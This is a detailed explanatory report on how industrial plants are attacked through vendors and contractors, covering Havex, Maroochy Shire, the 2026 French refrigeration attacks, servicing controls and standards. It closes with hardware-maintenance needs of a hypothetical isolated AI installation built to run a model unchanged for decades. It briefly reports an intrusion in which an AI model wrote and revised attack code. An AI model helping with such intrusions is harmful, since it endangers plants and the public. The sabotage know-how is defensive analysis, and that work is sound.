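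A plant with a live connection to its vendor has no air gap, but its managers may wrongly believe it is isolated. A contractor may have left a modem or mobile router in a cabinet, or someone may have plugged in a vendor's line for an afternoon and forgotten to unplug it. An attacker can also use a remote connection to get into the vendor's office, infect a service laptop there and wait for an engineer to take it to an isolated customer.

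### Havex and the altered installers

In 2013 and 2014 a group of spies hid malware in the software of three European vendors. Symantec named the group Dragonfly, and its main tool is usually known as Havex. The group had started with infected emails and hacked websites, according to ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), and then added vendors' download pages. That part of the campaign worked as follows:

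1. The attackers broke into the vendors' websites and replaced installers with altered copies. Hentunen and Tikkanen (2014), of the Finnish antivirus firm F-Secure, reported in *Havex Hunts for ICS/SCADA Systems* that the vendors were in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium. Two sold software for managing industrial equipment remotely, and the third made industrial cameras.
2. Customers downloaded the altered copies. Symantec found that one vendor noticed quickly, but only after 250 downloads. Another vendor's altered driver stayed online for at least six weeks in mid-2013, and the third vendor's software for about ten days in April 2014.
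3. The installer set up the genuine product and Havex together, so the engineer saw a normal installation.
4. Havex contacted one of the attackers' servers and fetched further components.
5. One component searched the local network for OPC servers. OPC is a standard that lets Windows programs exchange data with controllers from different makers. The component recorded each server's name, maker and version, and could also list its tags, the labels for individual measurements and devices.
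6. Havex sent the results back to the attackers.

Hentunen and Tikkanen found no component that tried to control equipment, so the attackers seem to have wanted information. They can learn roughly what a plant measures and switches from a list of tags, much as they can from the labels in a STEP 7 project. The search for tags could also have interrupted a plant by accident, because it made several common OPC products crash intermittently in ICS-CERT's tests.

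On an air-gapped network, Havex would have installed but stalled at the fourth step, unable to fetch its search component or report anything. That probably mattered little to this group, since two of the three vendors sold remote-access products and many of their customers must have had outside connections. Attackers who wanted sabotage could have avoided the need for a connection by putting a complete payload in the same installers, just as Stuxnet carried its full payload with it.

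The intended victims are less certain. Symantec thought the group was after energy companies. Joel Langill, a control-system security consultant, argued later in 2014 that the three vendors' products pointed to drug manufacturers. In 2022 the US Justice Department published charges against three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and alleged that the campaign had put malware on more than 17,000 devices.

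### A contractor's former supervisor at Maroochy Shire

In early 2000 Vitek Boden, who had helped to install the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, took control of parts of it by radio. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes the attack. Each of the shire's 142 pumping stations had a small computer that received commands and sent alarms over a two-way radio network. Boden had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the equipment, until he resigned in December 1999. He then applied for a job with the council, which rejected him.

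Over the following months, pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not arrive, and stations lost contact with the control centre. The system was new, so staff first suspected faulty equipment. An engineer from Hunter Watertech monitored the radio traffic and concluded that someone was sending messages as pumping station 14. He gave the real station a different number, so any further message from "14" had to be false. The intruder then switched to another station's number.

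On the evening of 23 April 2000, Boden disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped his car that night and found a two-way radio, a laptop with the contractor's software for configuring the stations, and a control computer of the kind the stations used. Commands he had sent on at least 46 occasions had spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

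Boden attacked through a radio network that accepted messages from anyone with the right equipment and a valid station number. He did not need the internet, and he did not cross an air gap if the definition rules out wireless links. Abrams and Weiss point out that he was an insider who had never worked for the organisation he attacked. Refusing to hire him could not take away what he had learned while working for the council's contractor.

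### The French supermarkets

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers triggered defrosting in fridges and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets. Defrosting warms the cooling parts to melt ice, and the attackers kept it running until the units heated up. At one store near Bordeaux, the attack probably began at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4 a.m. The cold room had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, the store's manager said in an interview quoted in ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. Economy minister Roland Lescure told parliament that the attack had hit around 700 sites, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. The counts that individual chains gave the press total closer to 500.

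The French supermarkets' first statements suggested that the attackers had come in through a supplier. E. Leclerc said a cyberattack had hit one of its refrigeration suppliers (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026). Les Mousquetaires, which owns Intermarché, blamed an attack on a service provider that managed its refrigeration (Eastern Eye, *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*). If so, one break-in at a contractor or manufacturer could have given the attackers access to hundreds of stores at once.

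Later evidence points to a more direct route. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, blamed weak passwords and the equipment's "direct exposure to the internet", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026). IPinfo, a company that scans the internet every week, had recorded this exposure before the attack. Its report *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* counts 1,331 French control pages for refrigeration controllers made by Danfoss, a Danish company, on 6 and 7 October. Anyone with the right address could open one. About 85 per cent ran software with known security flaws, and 1,019 had been online at the same address since March.

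Danfoss also hosts a central service, StoreView Web, for its customers. *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* (Doriane, 2026) distinguishes it from StoreView Browser, a control page hosted on the retailer's own systems. IPinfo counted pages that the controllers themselves served. A break-in at StoreView Web would mean that the attackers came in through the vendor's remote-management system, but nobody has published evidence of one. It also would not explain why the attack reached a Leclerc store that used equipment from Dixell, a brand owned by Danfoss's American competitor Copeland, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. A contractor that looked after both makes could explain it, so the attackers may still have reached some stores through a contractor.

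The attackers therefore probably connected straight to controllers in the stores rather than going through the vendor's central system, and logged in with weak passwords or used a known flaw. *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes one such flaw, in which the controller generated a password from the date and time. But IPinfo cautions that someone who can open a control page cannot necessarily log in, and nobody has said whether the attackers used any known flaw.

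The controllers were still online largely because of servicing. The head of Coopérative U, another chain, said its stores got their Danfoss systems from refrigeration contractors. Contractors used the internet connection to monitor temperatures remotely, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* reports that manuals for the Copeland and Dixell equipment included instructions to make the controllers reachable from the internet and treated a VPN, a private encrypted connection, as optional. The attackers could use internet connections set up for contractors without hacking any contractor.

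A second wave hit refrigeration systems in around a dozen European countries on the night of 1 November, according to Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*. That same night, someone changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. The evidence that a contractor's system was involved is stronger in that case. According to Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres de l'Établissement français*, the blood service said the attack had hit the monitoring and control systems of Coolworld, the Dutch company that maintained the rooms. The attackers set rooms normally kept at −30°C to heat to 110°C.

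Coolworld confirmed an incident in its remote monitoring software but blamed a component from another supplier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C*. The company has not explained how the attackers reached that component. They may have found it exposed on the internet, as they probably did at the supermarkets. The blood service lost nothing, because an on-call technician saw the temperatures rising and staff moved the plasma.

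French and Irish officials have since warned against leaving the equipment online and relying on a rule that accepts connections only from the contractor's network addresses. Ireland's cybersecurity centre said this should only be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. An attacker who had broken into the contractor's systems would be connecting from an approved address.

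### How often attackers come in through vendors

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often attackers enter industrial plants through vendor access. The security company TXOne Networks traced 96 per cent of industrial incidents in 2025 to compromised office IT systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. That figure does not distinguish between the ways attackers could have got into the office systems, such as a stolen vendor password or an employee's click on a bad link.

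Two 2025 reports suggest that outside access is a common weakness, but neither gives the vendors' share of incidents at industrial plants. In the SANS Institute's survey of industrial security staff, unauthorised external access accounted for half of the reported incidents, but this includes employees' remote access as well as vendors'. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that third parties played a part in 30 per cent of breaches, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. It covers every kind of business, and it counts flaws in a supplier's software as well as break-ins at suppliers.

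Investigators often can't find out how an attacker got in. After a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector, they examined a mobile router that a contractor had installed at a wind farm. The contractor had replaced the default password. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, investigators could not tell whether the attacker had somehow obtained the new password or had exploited a flaw in the router. A survey could reasonably count this case as vendor access, stolen credentials or neither.

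Many plants also keep too few records for anyone to investigate. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of industrial networks have monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. In 30 per cent of the cases Dragos handled in 2025, the trouble first came to light when operating staff noticed something odd.

There is better evidence that attackers deliberately target vendors' staff. From late 2024 into early 2025, a group that Dragos calls KAMACITE sent targeted emails to engineers and vendor employees in the European supply chain for industrial equipment, and kept up long conversations using the industry's vocabulary. KAMACITE has a record of gaining access for another group, ELECTRUM, which Dragos ties to the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016, so simple curiosity about suppliers is an unlikely motive. The published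 summary does not say whether the approaches worked.

Between March and July 2025, KAMACITE scanned internet-connected industrial devices in the United States, including operator screens, motor drives, power meters and mobile gateways. Dragos thought the order of the scans suggested an attempt to map whole control loops, from the operator's screen to the machine. It found no sign that the group had broken into any of the devices.

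### Whether process knowledge still protects plants

Many industrial security specialists think much of plants' safety comes from attackers not understanding the machinery. Kaspersky's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, described many recent attempts on industrial systems as "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". ZionSiphon, with its invented file names, fits that description.

SentinelLabs uncovered fast16, a sabotage program with parts dating from 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations. According to Symantec, one part acted only when a simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Very few attackers could have chosen that threshold, which uranium or plutonium reaches when explosives compress it in a nuclear weapon.

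The French attack needed far less expertise. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, told the Anadolu news agency that a 15-year-old could have done it. Amir Preminger, of the industrial security firm Claroty, agreed that it was unsophisticated, but said that nobody starts a defrost by mistyping a setting, so someone must have known what effect it would have. They can both be right, because defrosting is an ordinary function of the equipment and hundreds of stores used the same few controllers, so the attackers had to learn how to misuse it only once. The attack also seems to have been automated, since a technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second.

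Attackers' ignorance therefore protects a custom-built plant much better than it protects mass-produced equipment. It may still limit how well attackers can hide. In August 2026 Claroty demonstrated that a hacked Danfoss controller could turn off the cooling and report false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. The October attackers do not seem to have falsified temperatures everywhere, since monitoring staff at one Intermarché in Normandy saw irregular readings and alerted the manager.

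AI tools could weaken this protection, but there is little evidence so far that they have. In the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, the attacker used a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote and revised during the break-in, but the attack seems to have stopped at the industrial gateway. Kaspersky expects that industrial firms' own questions to public AI models will eventually help attackers, though it has not observed this. The supermarket attackers had little need for AI, and nobody has published evidence that they used it.

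An attacker with an AI model would still need the target plant's files to learn its addresses and labels, and some attackers are already collecting such files. Since at least March 2026, US agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran. The group connects to exposed controllers with the manufacturers' own configuration software. The FBI found that the group had copied project files and altered the values on operators' screens.

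An AI model could probably help an attacker understand a stolen project file, much as it helps an engineer with an unfamiliar program. No published case shows an attacker using AI this way and then damaging a plant. But if general engineering knowledge keeps getting easier to obtain, a plant's safety will depend more on keeping its drawings, labels and programs secret, and its contractors often hold copies of all three.

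## Controls on technicians, laptops and removable media

A plant can make a servicing visit much safer without banning contractors or USB drives. Most of the measures are simple and work well against ordinary malware. Stuxnet, however, would have got past every measure except checks on the controllers and the machinery.

### A visit to a strict plant

Suppose that the engineer who reprogrammed the steel furnace also services a turbine at an air-gapped power station. The turbine's controller needs a new program, and the station is strict about visitors. (The details are again invented, and few plants would do all of this.)

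The technician's employer books the visit two weeks ahead. The work order lists her name, the controller and the files she will bring, and the station confirms her identity and checks her criminal record. For the more important US grid systems, the CIP-004 standard already requires background checks and training. The revised version extends both requirements to people who administer computers shared by several virtual machines, according to *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Vetting can stop an agent who knows about the plot but has a weak cover story. If the 2019 account of the Dutch operation is right, vetting kept the first front company out of Natanz but not the second.

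During the visit, a member of staff escorts the technician. An escort who doesn't understand controllers can keep her out of other rooms but can't tell what she is loading. NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020), a general catalogue of security controls, therefore calls for a supervisor with the technical competence to follow the work. A plant can't easily provide one when nobody on its staff knows how to do the work.

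A plant can have a visiting technician leave her own laptop at the gate and use one that belongs to the plant, never goes online and runs only approved programs. This keeps out any malware her laptop picked up at her last customer's site, but it doesn't help if the file she has come to install is infected.

A guard plugs a technician's USB drive into a scanning station, a computer that checks incoming media and has no connection to the plant. If the scan finds nothing, he copies the listed files to a drive that the plant owns. This procedure follows NIST's two-page guide *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), which advises plants to buy their own media, treat all other media as untrusted, and scan drives before and after each use. The guide also recommends switching off Autorun, the Windows feature that can start a program when someone inserts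 a drive, and blocking unneeded USB ports, with epoxy if necessary.

The guard could burn the files to a write-once disc instead, as ICS-CERT recommended, so that an infected computer inside the plant can't add anything to it.

The station then checks that the files are genuine. To sign an update, a vendor reduces the file to a short number called a hash and encrypts it with a secret key. The station decrypts the hash with the vendor's public key and compares it with a hash of the file it received. If anyone has changed even one character, the two hashes will differ. The engineer's own program has no vendor signature, so her firm sends its hash separately, a check that NIST recommends for files travelling between a contractor and a plant's owner. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the file was clean when it left her office.

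Before using the program on the turbine, the station runs it for a day on a duplicate system, a spare controller connected to simulated sensors. A second engineer reads and approves the changes, and neither engineer can load the program alone. Two-person approval reduces the danger from a bribed or careless engineer, provided the second person actually reads the changes.

Once the new program is running, a staff member reads it back from the controller and compares it with the approved copy. He uses a separate workstation that he has good reason to think is clean, because Stuxnet hid its additions from anyone who read the controller from an infected one.

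The engineer's firm also wants to monitor the turbine from its office. The station allows this through a one-way data link, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. The link can send readings out but can't bring commands or updates in, so somebody still has to carry the updates into the plant.

When the technician leaves, the guard scans and wipes the drive, and the station closes her account and keeps the laptop and the project file. If a failed part must be sent away for repair, SP 800-53 requires a named person to approve its removal, and staff must erase its data before it leaves and check it before it returns to service, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MA-2*. Controls on departure are as important as those on arrival. Vitek Boden, for example, still had the contractor's configuration software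 four months after he resigned.

### Who has to follow the rules

NERC writes detailed compulsory rules on servicing for the North American electricity grid, and FERC, the US energy regulator, approves them. NERC ranks computer systems as low, medium or high impact according to the harm their failure could do to the grid. Elsewhere, a plant mostly has to write its requirements into contracts. It can cite IEC 62443-2-4, an international standard for firms that install and maintain control systems, or E187, the industry association SEMI's standard for chip-making equipment.

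| Standard | Current edition | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-003 | CIP-003-9, since 1 April 2026 | Operators of low-impact grid systems |
| CIP-010 | CIP-010-4, until CIP-010-5 takes effect on 1 July 2028 | Operators of medium- and high-impact grid systems |
| SP 800-53 | Release 5.2.0, August 2025 | US federal agencies; voluntary for others |
| NIST guidance on portable media (SP 1334) | September 2025 | Nobody; voluntary |
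| IEC 62443-2-4 | Second edition, 2023 | Service firms whose contracts require it |
| SEMI E187 | January 2022 | Equipment suppliers whose customers require it |

Most grid systems are in the low-impact group, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), so CIP-003 matters most in practice. The malware section of NERC's *CIP-003-9* is stricter about drives than about contractors' laptops. An operator must use a computer outside the grid system to scan every drive, and must deal with anything the scan finds before plugging the drive in. For a contractor's laptop, the operator only has to do one of several checks, such as reviewing how the contractor updates its antivirus software, and then decide whether to do anything more. An operator could therefore comply by documenting that review with an email, without anyone scanning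 the laptop.

NERC's *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material*, written for an earlier version of the rules, explains that most grid systems have no link to untrusted networks, so staff need laptops and drives to carry files in for maintenance. It also exempts devices that can't run antivirus software from having to use it. Jackson's *Transient Cyber Assets, Removable Media and PRC-005* explains that the rules classify a laptop as transient only if it stays connected for less than 31 days in a row.

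CIP-010 sets stricter rules for the more important systems. The operator must authorise who can use a laptop or drive, and where. It must also record a baseline of the software on each system and, for high-impact systems, check for changes at least every 35 days. A fixed baseline suits equipment that stays the same for years better than software that moves between servers, so the new version, CIP-010-5, allows other ways of managing changes. *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules, gives the 2028 date for CIP-010-5 and the other revised standards and allows operators to adopt them early.

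SP 800-53 is the most specific about maintenance tools. It requires an organisation to approve and monitor them, inspect technicians' tools for unauthorised changes, and check diagnostic media for malicious code. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, uses the same wording. NIST revised SP 800-53 in August 2025 to improve the security of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025).

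IEC 62443-2-4 lists what a contractor should be able to do, including background checks on its staff, malware protection, patching and secure remote access. A customer can pick the requirements it wants. Other parts of the series cover the plant itself. SEQRED's *USB Removable Media Security in ICS Networks*, a security firm's guide, links permissions for using removable media to part 3-3 and logging to part 2-1.

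SEMI E187 requires suppliers to build security into chip-making machines, including a supported operating system and protection against malware. E188, a companion standard published a month later, is more relevant to what went wrong at TSMC. It requires suppliers to scan new equipment for malware, along with the devices their technicians use for repairs and patches, according to SEMI. Taiwan's government published a certification programme for E187 in March 2026, set out in the Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026). Japan may make similar guidelines a condition of investment support, according to Electronic Design's *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab*.

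### How the controls would have fared

The next table rates the controls against seven of the documented cases. "Yes" means the control would probably have kept the malware or attacker out, or revealed the problem early. "No" means the attack would probably have got past it. A dash means the control does not apply because the attack took another route, and a question mark means too little is known to judge. The ratings are judgements from the published facts, since nobody has tested the controls against the original attacks.

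| Control | Stuxnet 0.5 | Stuxnet 2009–10 | US turbine | TSMC | Davis-Besse | Havex | Maroochy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and escort | No | No | No | – | – | – | No |
| Plant-owned laptop | No | No | – | – | – | No | ? |
| Malware scan | No | No | Yes | Yes | – | ? | – |
| Write-once media | No | ? | ? | – | – | No | – |
| Signature or hash check | No | ? | ? | ? | – | Yes | – |
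| Test on a duplicate system | No | No | Yes | Yes | – | ? | – |
| Two-person approval | No | No | No | ? | – | No | – |
| One-way data link | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Comparison from a clean computer | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | ? |
| Independent physical measurement | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Scanning would have failed against Stuxnet because no scanner recognised the code at the time. A list of approved programs, which NIST also recommends, doesn't depend on recognising malware. But the code hidden in project files ran when an engineer opened them in STEP 7, which would have been on the list. The list could have blocked that code only if it also covered every library that STEP 7 loads.

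Signature checks depend on the vendor keeping its signing key secret. A ban on unsigned drivers might have hampered the June 2009 version of Stuxnet, but not the 2010 versions, whose drivers the attackers signed with a stolen certificate. Even after Verisign revoked the certificate, an isolated workstation would have kept accepting the signature until someone carried in a list of revoked certificates.

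Signature checks would probably have been more useful against Havex, because a customer who required a valid vendor signature would have rejected the altered installers. This protection requires the vendor to sign its software and keep the signing key away from its web server. Even then, an attacker who breaks into the vendor's build computers can get malware signed along with the vendor's own software.

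An infected project file is the hardest case because the engineer has to open it to do her job. It arrives from the right contractor on the expected day, and its hash matches. Using a plant-owned laptop doesn't help, because she opens the file on that laptop. A plant could accept only the text of the program and rebuild the project on its own workstation, but this takes longer and requires someone on the staff who knows STEP 7 well.

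A day's test on a spare controller would have missed Stuxnet, mainly because both attacks began only after far more than a day of normal running. Setting the clock forward wouldn't have exposed the rotor attack either, because that code counted speed readings. The station would have done better to use a clean computer to compare the spare controller's program with the approved copy.

For Stuxnet, the two controls marked "Yes" would not have kept the attack out, but they would have detected it if someone had checked before too many centrifuges broke. The French supermarkets are not in the table because nobody had to carry anything in for those attacks. A one-way link would probably have kept those attackers out while still letting contractors monitor the temperatures, but the contractors would have had to go to the store to change a setting.

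### Measuring the machinery itself

At Natanz, a pressure gauge or speed sensor with its own wiring and display would have shown different readings from the control-room screens. Joe Weiss, the control-system engineer who co-wrote the study of Maroochy Shire, thinks policymakers have missed this lesson. In Control's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025), he criticised the witnesses at the congressional hearing two days earlier for discussing only network security. He argued that Stuxnet used networks to deliver its code but did its damage by manipulating the physical process. Monitoring the process sensors directly would have exposed the false readings, while network traffic would not have shown the state of the equipment.

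Weiss notes that many sensors and valve actuators can't support protections such as multi-factor authentication, so policies that rely on those protections don't cover them. Weiss also notes that sabotage can look like an ordinary breakdown, as it did at Natanz, in which case nobody calls the security staff.

He is right that attention goes to networks. In an opening statement printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Eric Swalwell praised a government programme that places sensors on private companies' networks. The latest grid rule, CIP-003-11, also focuses on network connections. FERC approved it in March 2026, and it adds three controls for low-impact systems, which authenticate remote users, protect their credentials in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that operators would have to detect intruders but not respond to them.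 FERC replied that low-impact operators must already have incident response plans. The exchange did not mention sensors. The rule takes effect in Ontario on 1 July 2029, according to IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), and the three-year delay in NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) leads to the same date in the United States.

The case for concentrating on networks is that most incidents start there. TXOne traced nearly all industrial incidents in 2025 to office IT systems. It sells security products and may have overestimated the share, but no rival figure contradicts it. The insurer Resilience, cited by TechTarget, found that ransomware caused 90 per cent of its manufacturing customers' losses between March 2021 and February 2026. An extra pressure gauge does not protect against ransomware, and it would not have helped TSMC or Davis-Besse.

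Weiss also has a commercial interest, since he runs a control-system consultancy, but his argument about sabotage is sound. Most plants have more to fear from criminals than from a foreign state, so it makes sense for them to secure their networks first. A plant that somebody might want to sabotage also needs independent measurements, because an attacker who has taken over both the controller and the screens can hide almost any other sign of tampering.

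A separate speed reading taken at the motors would have exposed the rotor attack. But if version 0.5 falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, as Langner suspects, a second display wired to the same sensors would have shown the same wrong pressure, and the plant would have needed separate sensors. If the contractor who services the controllers also installs and calibrates those sensors on the same visit, the second measurement is not very independent.

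### Why plants skip the controls

TSMC staff skipped a scan that the company's rules required, and TSMC then automated the check. Automation is probably the right approach wherever people do the same job thousands of times, because a written procedure depends on everyone remembering it even when they are busy.

The rules are hardest to follow during urgent repairs. When a turbine has stopped and a technician arrives with the fix on a USB drive, staff are reluctant to spend half an hour scanning the drive, let alone a day testing the fix on a duplicate system. The grid standard CIP-003-9 allows for this by suspending its requirements on laptops and drives under "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which include equipment failures affecting safety or the grid's reliability. Some such exception is necessary, but it applies when outsiders and new software are most likely to come in.

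Warranty and service terms can also limit a plant's control over which laptops and security software are used on its machines. A supplier that guarantees a machine may insist on using its own laptop, or refuse to support a computer on which the customer has installed antivirus software. TSMC could patch its tools only with the supplier's help. Such a buyer can't do much after delivery, which is a good reason for standards like E187 and E188 to make suppliers responsible for securing their equipment.

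Old equipment is another obstacle. Since 2008, FERC has allowed exceptions so that grid operators don't have to scrap long-lived equipment that can't meet a requirement. Operators currently have to apply, explain what they will do instead, and plan for ending the exception. The revised standards will let them decide for themselves that a system can't comply, for example because it is a sealed device with few settings. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved this change but worried about losing oversight. It ordered NERC to set criteria, make operators report when they use the exception, and submit anonymised totals every year.

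Paperwork also costs money, though not much per operator. FERC put the compliance burden of CIP-003-11 at about $25 million for 1,673 organisations, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, or roughly $15,000 each over three years. Vendor contracts can be harder to manage. Morgan Lewis warns that auditors may want a vendor's documents overnight, and that an operator who can't prove compliance will often receive a finding of non-compliance, even if a vendor does the work. Operators therefore have a strong reason to collect documents, but the documents don't prove that a vendor's laptops are free of malware.

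There seem to be no published figures on how many plants carry out these checks, how often they scan technicians' drives or inspect their tools, or how many infections this prevents. An unsigned guide for auditors, trackr.live's *MA — Maintenance*, suggests asking for scan results instead of the policy, and calls it "theater" when an organization claims to inspect tools but has no inspection records. ABS Consulting's *NERC CIP-003-9 Compliance Action Guide* cites a 2019 NERC assessment which found that a large percentage of low-impact sites allowed outside firms to connect remotely. The guide gives no number, and the assessment came before the current rules on vendor access. NERC's annual totals should eventually show how often grid operators claim that their equipment can't meet a requirement, but not how often technicians skip the scan.

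## Why a long-running isolated AI installation would still need outside technicians

An isolated AI installation, a site that runs AI models without connections to outside networks, would still need outside help because computers break, and many repairs need parts, software or staff from the manufacturers. This would be true even if the site existed so that nobody could change the models for decades. The owner of such a site would find a ban on visitors most appealing, since it would remove the need to check them.

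Suppose several states sign an arms treaty and agree to let an AI model judge whether each is complying. All have tested the model, and each worries that another will tamper with it. They install it on 1,000 servers with 8,000 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing for AI), cut every network link and plan to run it unchanged for thirty years. Inspectors bring in reports on discs, and the rulings come out on paper.

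No state has announced a site like this, but the technical components exist. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that it describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

### Copying goals without errors

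Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, would make it possible to fix an institution's goals. The institution could store a detailed description of its values perfectly, and AI systems could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

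The claim about storage depends on digital error correction. Suppose the treaty site keeps three copies of the model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior. Each month it compares the copies and corrects any bit that differs from the other two. A large model might have 16 trillion bits of weights. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a month, every copy gets about 16,000 errors, but the correction fails only if the same bit flips in two copies in the same month. That would happen about once in 1,700 years. With five copies, the same bit would have to flip in three, which would happen about once in 500 billion years. Copies at distant sites protect against fires and floods in much the same way.

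Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt an institution built like this. Sabotage with an infected drive counts as intelligent action, so they don't claim that copying alone would prevent it.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors in different copies are independent and that somebody replaces a dead drive before the others fail. Extra copies protect only the stored files. A faulty chip can read the correct weights and still compute the wrong answer, so the site also needs working processors.

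For the longest periods, Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend. It would presumably control the factories that make its hardware, and its AI systems could do the repairs. The treaty site is much weaker and has to buy parts from an outside world that keeps changing, so it could still depend on outsiders even if the argument about goals is entirely right.

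### What breaks in a large cluster

The most detailed recent figures come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It averaged 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Reliability seems to have improved. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers if each held eight GPUs.

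The table shows what share of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job came from each kind of part, and the usual remedy for each. Most of the rest came from software, reboots, maintenance and communication timeouts.

| Part | Share of interruptions | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% | Restart or reset; a new GPU if errors return |
| Cards and drives on the server's internal connections | 18.0% | Reset, new firmware or a new part |
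| GPU processor | 7.4% | Reset or a new GPU |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% | Reseat or replace |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% | New firmware or a new drive |
| Servers' main memory | 0.3% | A new memory module |
| Cooling | 0.3% | Repair of pumps, fans or pipes |

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces figures from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which GPU memory errors made up an even larger share of failures, 38.9 per cent, in a cluster of roughly 1,500 servers.

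Cooling caused only two interruptions in Meta's job, and the breakdown doesn't list power equipment. Cooling and power equipment still need regular servicing, because pumps wear out, filters clog and backup batteries lose capacity. Data centres generally schedule this work, so it rarely stops a job. This industrial machinery often has programmable controllers like those at Natanz, so the firm that services the chillers may bring in its own laptop.

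Firmware is the hardest item for an isolated site to maintain on its own. Salpekar and colleagues found that a growing number of drive failures came from a single fatal firmware bug, which stopped drives from saving new data. A site could replace a failed drive with an identical spare, but the spare would have the same bug. Only the manufacturer could properly fix it, and somebody would have to carry the fix into the site.

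Larger clusters fail more often because they have more components that can fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure of a link between a server's network card and a switch would probably come within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one failure of any kind every 18 minutes at that scale. Scaling up the rate from their smaller job would predict one about every 50 minutes, so failures may increase faster than the number of machines. Estimates for the treaty site are therefore rough.

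### Faults that need a visit

At Meta's rate, the treaty site's 1,000 servers would have about 840 interruptions a year. Many would not need a technician to visit. Salpekar and colleagues say that a reboot typically cleared crashes in the servers' operating system, and software can order a reboot.

*Leto* (2026) distinguishes faults after which training can resume on the same hardware from faults that first need a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where it resolved 73 per cent. At those rates, between about 230 and 650 of the treaty site's yearly interruptions would need more than a restart. Some of these would need only a reset, which, like a restart, doesn't take a technician.

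*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If that means the share of servers failing, the treaty site would have 240 to 600 failures a year. Over thirty years, this estimate and the previous one both give roughly 7,000 to 20,000 faults.

These failure rates are probably high for a site that only runs a finished model. Training keeps thousands of GPUs working in step, so one failure stops the job and is counted. The treaty site could send its questions to another server and repair the broken one later. But newer hardware is not always more reliable. *Leto* cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

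The fault rate would also change over thirty years. *AIReSim* (2026) describes the usual "bathtub" curve, with many systematic faults when hardware is new, fewer in mid-life and many again near the end. Each new generation of servers would restart the curve, and the makers' engineers would be on site to fix the early faults.

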